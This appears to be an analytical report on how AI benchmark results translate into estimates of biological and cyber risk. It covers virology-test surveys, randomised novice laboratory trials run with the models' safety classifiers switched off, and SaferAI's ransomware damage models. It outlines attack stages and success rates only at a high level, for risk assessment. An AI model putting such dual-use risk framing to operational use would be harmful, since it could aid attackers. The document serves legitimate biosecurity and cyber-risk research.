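A good score shows that a system can give useful advice to someone whose experiment has failed, but not that a beginner could carry out the advice or would know enough to ask for it. SecureBio partly accepts that a beginner might not know enough to ask, but replies that tutorials and the same AI systems can bring a beginner to the stage where expert help is needed. It also states that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", since it covers only standard techniques with everyday uses. Developers still use the test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of practical virology knowledge.

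SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether an AI system that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none used language models in their work at the time. If professionals are this slow to adopt a useful tool, would-be attackers may be too, and the risk could rise much later than test scores do.

### Experts and superforecasters

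The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. The two groups do not always agree, and either can give the higher estimate. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers an earlier tournament by the same institute, in which superforecasters gave a 0.8% probability to a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and experts gave 3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

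The agreement between experts and superforecasters on biological risk is some evidence for their estimates, because the two groups probably have different biases. Many of the experts chose to work on biosecurity, presumably in part because they consider it important, and the superforecasters have no such stake. But both groups draw on much the same public evidence. The superforecasters also earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and success there does not show that someone can distinguish a probability of 0.3% from one of 0.03%.

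### What safeguards would change

For the questions about safeguards, participants assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a living virus. They then considered two kinds of measure. Under the first, AI developers would have to keep the weights of their most capable models closed and protect those models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse). Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen both customers and orders.

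If half of non-experts could make a virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with both measures in place. The measures would therefore remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). They would also bring the risk back close to the baseline if AI enabled only 10% of non-experts. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive and an author of the study, told TIME that "there are good policy responses" to the risk.

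This is the study's most encouraging result, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The Belfer Center notes that US rules have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. Keeping the most capable models closed would also achieve less once open-weight models, which lag behind them, reached the same biological capability. The respondents had to judge for themselves how well the measures would work, so the 0.4% reflects their confidence in safeguards and is not evidence that safeguards work.

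### The missed date

Most participants expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match the top team in virology after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached the capability on long written answers.

Much of the progress had already happened when the participants made their forecasts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat about three quarters of the virologists. But SecureBio did not publish its results until April 2025, and according to TIME the participants did not know that Donoughe was testing AI systems for this ability.

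The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test. AI has since passed it, but the experts might not put the risk at 1.5% now, because they have also learned how it happened, and that could change their estimate. TIME's headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely seems to depend on their estimate now being 1.5%.

Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance that AI progress will be very fast. The expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5% in that case and 0.17% otherwise, so the baseline is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. The expert also believes that AI will pass the virology test by early 2026 only if progress is very fast, so the forecast conditional on a pass is 1.5%, the same as the survey's median. That estimate still holds if AI passes because progress is very fast, but it should fall back towards 0.3% if the expert learns that AI passed because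 the test was easier than expected. The pass would then no longer show that progress is very fast.

Both explanations have some support. The virologists' low scores suggest that the test was easier for AI to pass than its description implies, and the models' rapid improvement suggests that the participants underestimated AI in general. The survey results do not show which explanation the experts would accept.

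The participants were wrong about when AI would pass the test, but their 1.5% forecast of what would follow could still be right, and most of the experts had studied laboratories and biosecurity, not AI research. Their low expectation of an early pass also followed from their other answers. Anyone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% after an early pass cannot put the chance of an early pass above 20%, because otherwise that possibility alone would push the overall figure above 0.3%. The missed date does show that the participants had an outdated picture of AI, which weakens any conditional forecast that relied on it, though the forecast could be either too high or too low.

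The later survey's panel gave its median of 0.3% several months after o3 had matched the top team. If people generally drew the conclusion in TIME's headline, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because the panel had different members and some may not have known about o3's result. A repeat survey of the original experts would be a better test, and the institute told TIME in 2025 that it planned one.

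### A sign of risk or a cause of it

More generally, the survey gives the risk that experts would expect on hearing the test result, not the risk that the virology skill causes. In the same example, the expert's forecast rises from 0.3% to 1.5% even though nothing in the example requires the skill to contribute to the risk. The expert takes a pass as a sign that AI progress is fast, and fast progress might be dangerous for other reasons. If so, removing the skill from a model would hardly reduce the risk. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how much risk the skill causes, which is the uplift in a risk model. The survey could also understate that risk, since fast AI progress might bring better vaccines and so hide some of the harm that the skill does.

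Two medians suggest that respondents treated the written test partly as a sign of wider progress. They put the risk slightly higher if AI did well on the test (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%), although the second is much closer to an actual attack. With only 46 experts, a gap this small may just be noise, but the second figure would probably be clearly higher if respondents were thinking only about what each capability would enable people to do.

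### One number for the total risk

Asking for the total risk has an advantage over multiplying parameters, because the answer can include routes that nobody has listed and links between factors that a modeller would have to assume. Spelling out every step also does not guarantee agreement. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

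A single number does not show the reasoning behind it. An expert who raises a forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% may be thinking of more attackers, more skilful attackers or more accidents. A survey of opinions provides neither a sound account of how AI could increase the risk nor a robust way of testing it, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published while the survey was under way, argues that a confident answer needs both.

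Donoughe suggested a mechanism to TIME. Safety experts have long thought that terrorist groups struggle to work out why experiments fail, and AI could now give many more people the expertise to do so. This is plausible, and the virology test was designed to address it, but the medians do not show whether respondents had it in mind. Respondents who expected DNA screening and closed weights to remove most of the added risk were presumably thinking of attackers less capable than a state laboratory, which these safeguards would probably do little to stop. But for the safeguard questions, respondents had to assume that non-experts could make a virus, so they may have had different attackers in mind for the virology scenario.

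Researchers have since begun working to link test results to the risk of harm. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a shift from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it adds to people's ability to do harm. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announces a review of how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

The small probabilities are a harder problem. At a risk of either 0.3% or 1.5%, 2028 will most likely pass without such an epidemic, which would be almost no evidence about which figure was right. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. An epidemic would be more informative, but a single one could still happen by chance if the lower figure were right, and it might be hard to establish that people had caused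 it.

The researchers replied, according to TIME, that the results point in a worrying direction even if the exact numbers are doubtful. Rosenberg said that "near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk". This is a fair defence of the direction, and perhaps of the fivefold rise too, because estimates that are all ten times too high still give the right ratio. But the added risk would then be 0.12 percentage points a year instead of 1.2, and the case for costly safeguards depends on its size.

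In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute said it planned to develop better methods for forecasting unlikely events. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, from September 2026, uses AI models to research and forecast catastrophic risks, including biological ones, every week. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Weekly updates should keep forecasts from becoming as outdated as the one for the virology test. The institute reports that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on a standard set of questions, but neither the models' record nor the superforecasters' can show whether a yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

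## Trials with novices and how they changed the estimates

Researchers can measure one input of the biological models by experiment, which is how much AI helps an unskilled person in a laboratory, although they cannot measure the yearly risk of an epidemic this way. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Righetti is a senior author of the trial, and his model of lone attackers depends heavily on the quantity it measured.

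### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates studying science or engineering. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or about four weeks of full-time work. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory with harmless materials and had goals but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

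The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together model the making of a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9).

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
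| Core task B | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference on task A came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed task A, compared with 63% of the other group. That difference is significant, but the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

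Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group that leads at one step will usually still lead at the next.

The results also show that multiplying average success rates for separate steps can make a risk model's estimate several times too low, even if each rate is right. In the internet group, 6.6% of people completed all three tasks, whereas only about 1% would have done so if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12). The same people tended to succeed repeatedly, and the trial opened task C only to people who had made progress on task A.

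### Effects the trial could have missed

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. Their pilot work suggested that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would, and they chose the number of participants to detect a gap of that size. With so few finishers, one or two lucky people can swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

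The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a base success rate of 6.6%, those would be rises to about 12% and 17%.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74–2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69–2.35). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, although this conclusion depends on the pooling.

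Righetti's model sets its laboratory threshold at a rise of ten percentage points. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval is 6.9 points, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not cross that threshold. But the threshold assumes a longer trial in which the control group also has some AI. More time might let AI help more, while AI in the control group would narrow the gap between the groups.

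The internet group's 6.6% is useful on its own because experts had disagreed about what novices can do unaided. Righetti had put science graduates' chance of making a virus at 1%, with an interval from 0.1% to 4%. The trial's figure is higher, but the 1% could still be right because the trial's tasks were easier than actually making a virus. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project.

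### A fourfold gain on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect with models of about the same age. In the study, 57 novices solved biology problems from eight test sets on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets with expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

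*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the absolute rates behind the ratio, about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The gain of 12 percentage points is substantial, but novices with AI were still usually wrong.

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. On a computer task, AI can supply the whole answer. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so a novice could do well just by copying. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the AI's advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Participants in the Active Site trial evidently found these skills hard to learn from text, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

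Safeguards do not explain the difference, because they were off in the laboratory trial and on in the computer study. Even with them on, 90% of the computer study's participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The two results are closer than they look from 4.16 and 0.79 alone, because the pooled laboratory estimate for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62 and the computer study's interval starts at 2.63.

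A risk model needs the computer result to estimate how AI affects planning and the trial result to estimate how it affects laboratory success. A modeller who applied the computer result's multiplier of 4.16 to the laboratory step would have predicted that about 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which is five times the actual share.

### What forecasters had predicted

By coincidence, the median forecast was also 27%. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast the share of each trial group that would complete the core tasks.

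| Respondents | Median forecast, internet group | Median forecast, AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All experts | 20% | 40% |
| Virology experts only | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest out. With groups this small, the differences between them could be due to chance. The virologists also did better on one point. They greatly overestimated novices in general, but their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.33, almost exactly the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner while judging the value of AI advice fairly well. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.)

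Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

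These changes are small for such a surprising result, and their exact size is doubtful because a footnote gives the full sample's starting median as 0.2%, while the main text gives 0.3%. The direction is clearer, since nearly three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The range of estimates also narrowed, though some of that may come from people seeing each other's answers rather than from the trial.

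The change was small partly because respondents had not expected much danger from novices. Their median forecasts implied a gain of 15 points from AI, more than Righetti's threshold requires, but their median risk estimate was 0.3%. In his model, the risk is about 1% once AI has crossed the threshold.

### A curve from trial results to outbreak risk

Survey respondents also imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and forecast the 2028 outbreak risk for several possible results. Their answers form a curve relating measured capability to the probability of harm, which few other publications provide.

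| Success in the AI group | Compared with 5% | Median yearly outbreak risk | Compared with 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Same | 0.3% | Same |
| 25% | 5 times | 0.7% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.3% | 4.3 times |

If AI made novices five times as successful, the forecast risk would roughly double. The three data points lie close to a straight line, with risk rising by a little over 0.2 percentage points for every ten-percentage-point increase in novice success. Extending the line to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%, which suggests that around two thirds of the present risk does not come from novices. This is plausible because the question also covers accidents, states and trained biologists, and Righetti's model likewise attributes most of the baseline risk to biologists.

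The curve can be compared with Righetti's model by the rise in novices' success in percentage points or by the multiple. A rise of ten points adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk on the curve and 0.9 in his model. However, he starts from a success rate of 1%, so his ten points are an elevenfold increase. A tenfold increase on the curve takes the risk to 1.3%, close to his 1.05%. Multiples are probably the fairer comparison, because the trial's tasks are easier than making a virus, and a given score on them corresponds to a lower rate of real success. Still, a developer that put a trial result into either model would have to choose between points and multiples, and the choice changes the answer more than fourfold.

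On the same curve, the largest gain inside the 2025 trial's confidence interval, 6.9 points, corresponds to roughly 0.14 percentage points of added yearly risk. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 3,500 deaths a year. So the trial makes a large effect unlikely, but it cannot show that the added harm was small by the standards of other industries.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the curve. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. At that success rate, the curve gives a risk of about 0.75%, but the median risk forecast was 0.3%. Medians from different questions need not fit together exactly, but a gap this wide suggests that people respond more strongly to a result they are given than to their own expectation of the same result. As in the 2025 survey, respondents may also have read a high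 score partly as a sign of fast AI progress, though this is less of a problem with a randomised trial, which measures the effect of access to AI.

### What a 2025 result says about the models of late 2026

No randomised laboratory trial with later models appears to have been published. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations up to July 2026. Besides Active Site's trial, it lists two laboratory trials, both from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The developer Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials were at an early stage in November 2026.

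The most direct evidence about newer models comes from a reanalysis of the old trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for core task B, which begins with planning that needs only a computer. The notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had planned incorrectly: 27 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who planned correctly, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choice, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle when only 12 succeeded.

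Wrong advice from the models therefore explains part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have passed task B, twice the actual share. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been more skilled at lab work.

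Even perfect planning on task B would have had a limited effect on the main outcome. Only 14 people in the AI group passed task C, so at most 18% of the group could have completed all three tasks. That would have been 12 percentage points above the internet group, just over Righetti's threshold, but only if all 14 had passed the other two tasks. Newer models would have to help with task C too for the effect to be clearly larger. They might, but the reanalysis of task B provides no evidence that they would.

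Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill still protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group mastered task A, which many experts had expected to depend on learning beside a skilled person, but only one in eight managed task C.

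Recent models also have weaknesses in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. But choosing the next experiment in drug discovery is harder than following a known procedure, so the low scores are only mildly reassuring about novices using AI. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

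Trial results depend on how participants use the model as well as on the model itself. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more did no better at task A. Righetti (2026), writing for METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that trials may understate what a model can do if participants are slow to learn to use it. People have had more than a year of practice since the trial, and better tools could raise uplift even without better models.

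After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. That is less than half of what the same panel had first predicted for 2025. These forecasts probably give too much weight to one null result. The respondents made them before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with bad advice, and forecasters had already expected AI to do well on the virology test years later than it did. But the respondents had just learned how badly benchmark scores predicted laboratory success, and nothing published since has shown that the gap between the two has closed.

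The internet group's result should stay valid for longer than the AI group's, since it does not depend on any model. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A repeat should also be larger. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point rise from 6.6%, and the 2025 groups had 76 and 77.

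## Cyber models that turn benchmark scores into yearly damage

Benchmarks of hacking skill are much quicker to run than trials with novices, and developers can run them on every new model. But nobody has measured how much more often criminals succeed with a model that solves 60% of the tasks than with one that solves 20%. SaferAI therefore asked cybersecurity experts to estimate this difference, first for a single step of one attack and later for whole attacks, with results in dollars of damage a year.

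### The pilot of March 2025

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group is to create and deploy working malware with AI's help. In their scenario, the group uses targeted emails to trick its way into a large American company, installs the malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts judged only the malware step, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group could use the AI without restrictions. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

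The experts judged the AI's ability by its results on Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a small program or system. Each exercise has a first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took. The researchers chose five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest the AI could solve and estimated the group's chance of success. They had 15 minutes per exercise, including five to discuss it in one of two panels.

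Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding what was asked, so the published estimates for the harder exercises come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The table gives simple averages of their revised estimates for the first four exercises.

| First-solve time of the hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
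|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

The two groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated exercises do not test, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. One member of Group B wrote of the fourth exercise, "I could not do this challenge within 4hrs", but put the group's chance of success at only 33%.

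Discussion brought the experts' estimates closer together within each group. One expert in Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% on the fourth exercise, and one in Group B lowered theirs from 75% to 30% on the first. The result is therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. If the organisers had divided the experts differently, the range might have been much narrower.

The experts also asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the exercise every time or only once. Some thought an exercise could take a long time because it was tedious rather than difficult, which may explain why Group A's estimate fell slightly at the third exercise. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

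Murray and colleagues concluded that scenarios need more detail and that building more exercises of this kind would not help. They wanted tests that resemble real attacks more closely, or trials that compare attackers with and without AI. But nine months later, Cybench still supplied half the evidence for their much larger study.

### From one step to nine attacks

In their December 2025 methodology, Murray and colleagues expanded the pilot into six steps: choose scenarios, break each attack into stages, estimate the baseline risk, choose key risk indicators, ask experts about uplift, and simulate the total. They intend the method to cover all the risks the EU's Code of Practice treats as systemic, including biological weapons and loss of control, but developed it mainly on cyberattacks.

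The companion cyber report applies the method to nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. It grades attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the best units of leading states.

| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Fraud by email, using altered invoices |
| One to three criminals | Theft of data using bought passwords |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details |
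| About ten professional criminals | Flooding a company's online services with traffic |
| About ten professional criminals | Ransomware at a small firm |
| About ten professional criminals | Ransomware at a large company |
| Leading state-level institution | Sabotage of a regional power company |
| Leading state-level institution | Sabotage of a large power company |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker |

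Murray and colleagues favoured common attacks, removed unrealistic ones, and kept only those for which they expected AI to make a real difference. The nine they kept are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and the share of them that shows uplift is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

The researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It lists 14 "tactics", or goals, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another, and the techniques that serve each goal. The researchers included a tactic in a model only if failing at it would end the attack. The experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic for an attacker who has succeeded at the one before. This avoids treating the stages as unrelated, an assumption that would have made a prediction of the laboratory trial's main result several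 times too low.

Each scenario then becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Arrows run from the AI's benchmark results to the number of attackers, the success rates and the other factors. When a user changes a benchmark result, the network recalculates the distribution of yearly damage.

### The baseline for small-firm ransomware

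The report works through one baseline in full, in which groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software. They copy each firm's data, lock the originals, and demand money to unlock the data and to keep it private.

The researchers start from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a 90% credible interval of 1 to 40.

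Three rough calculations gave different estimates of how many attempts a group makes a year. A group's working time would allow about 150, known successes implied 350, and a group that needed one ransom a month to stay motivated would have to make 400. The researchers chose 200, with an interval of 75 to 500.

The second calculation shows how sensitive such numbers are to their assumptions. It assumes three or four successes per person per year, multiplies by ten people, and divides by a success rate of about 10%, which gives about 350 attempts. But some of the evidence counts victims per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group. If a group has three or four successes a year, the result is about 35 attempts. The chosen figure of 200 implies about 13 successes per group, which lies between the two readings.

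An attempt succeeds if the group passes nine uncertain stages. The most likely values run from 50% for getting malicious code to run, through 60% for the initial break-in, to 90% for collecting data. Their product is 6.4%. For the harm, the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. The baseline is then:

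**10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year**

Murray and colleagues check this against known ransom payments. The ten groups would collect about $21 million a year. If the other affiliates earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the data company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the first three factors taken together but does not test the recovery cost, which makes up 80% of the harm and comes mainly from a survey of victims.

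### How a benchmark result enters the model

The researchers considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or having an AI system mark the answers. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers used the version of its tasks in which the AI has to find the flaw itself.

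The risk model represents an AI system's capability by the hardest task it can solve, so the tasks have to be ranked by difficulty. Cybench tasks can be ranked by their first-solve times. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert then ranked some of the tasks as a check.

The model also assumes that a system able to solve one task can solve every easier one, but real systems have uneven abilities. In late 2025, the best agent with published results had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Ranks 1 through 14 add up to 105, and including rank 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much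 harder ones.

Murray and colleagues call this procedure imperfect, noting that the agent had three tries at each task, which makes it look more capable, and that the public results did not include newer models, which probably matters more. The version for human experts, who saw only five tasks from each benchmark, may also contain a mistake. The researchers represented late-2025 AI by a task that the appendix ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task is too hard for the agent by the researchers' own rule, and they should have used the one ranked 3rd.

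For Cybench, they used the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 42 exercises now in the collection. They assumed these were the easiest. The hardest exercise they had asked about among these had a first-solve time of 43 minutes.

### The nine human experts

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts about the small-firm scenario, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. They did this twice, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between.

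Experts identified obstacles that a better AI system might not remove. Some expected new groups to start attacking, but others said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting accepted. LockBit, once the largest ransomware gang, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could save existing groups many hours of technical work, but they might not attack much more often because that would attract attention. Experts were more confident about the initial break-in. They thought an AI system that could solve only the easier benchmark tasks would hardly help, but one that could solve the hardest could bring the success rate close to 100%.

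The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task, while that over probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability that starts at 60% can rise by at most two thirds, but the number of groups has no such limit.

Some answers also suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI ability. Experts whose answers were far from the average might sensibly have given wider ranges. Some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average.

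### Simulated experts

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and human experts needed a great deal of time to estimate just one scenario. So the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of people for the other eight. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and had it answer once as each. A second round made little difference. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible ones.

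They also ran the simulated panel on the small-firm scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies the quantities together. If the simulated panel's figures for the number of groups, the attempts and the harm were each half the human figures, the total would be an eighth as high, and if each were 70% lower, it would be about one thirty-seventh as high.

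The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues accept that the results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low. However, no one knows whether the human estimates are right. Their average depends heavily on a few very high values, and the nine experts, who agreed to spend weeks on AI risk, may expect more of AI than their colleagues do.

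The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, as expected when one model writes all the answers. The descriptions given to the model may have pushed the numbers down. They assign each simulated expert a "bias", and the network defence specialist's is "Conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". Another of the five experts is "Risk-averse", which could push the numbers either way. Running the panel again without these phrases would show how much they affect the results.

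The simulated panel also differed in sometimes estimating less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task. This is inconsistent, since under the instructions the system could also solve the easier ones. The lower estimates may still be informative, because a hard cryptography exercise may have less to do with breaking into a firm than an easier one about web software. Some human experts made similar comments about the tasks.

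*Scalable Delphi* (2026), published two months later, makes the general case for such panels. It argues that language models have learned from so much technical writing that they may be able to give useful probability estimates, cheaply enough for wide use and quickly enough to follow new threats. It adds that the estimates would be easy to reproduce and audit. These are advantages over a human study that takes weeks or months. But a panel can repeat the same error every time, and for most of these factors there is no correct answer to check against.

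### From benchmark to dollars

The appendix to the cyber report gives the simulated panel's estimates for small-firm ransomware with AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025, and with AI that can solve essentially everything in both benchmarks (saturation). The table compares the most likely values with the baseline. The last row shows the product of each set of values, calculated by hand, as in the report's baseline.

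| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly damage | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

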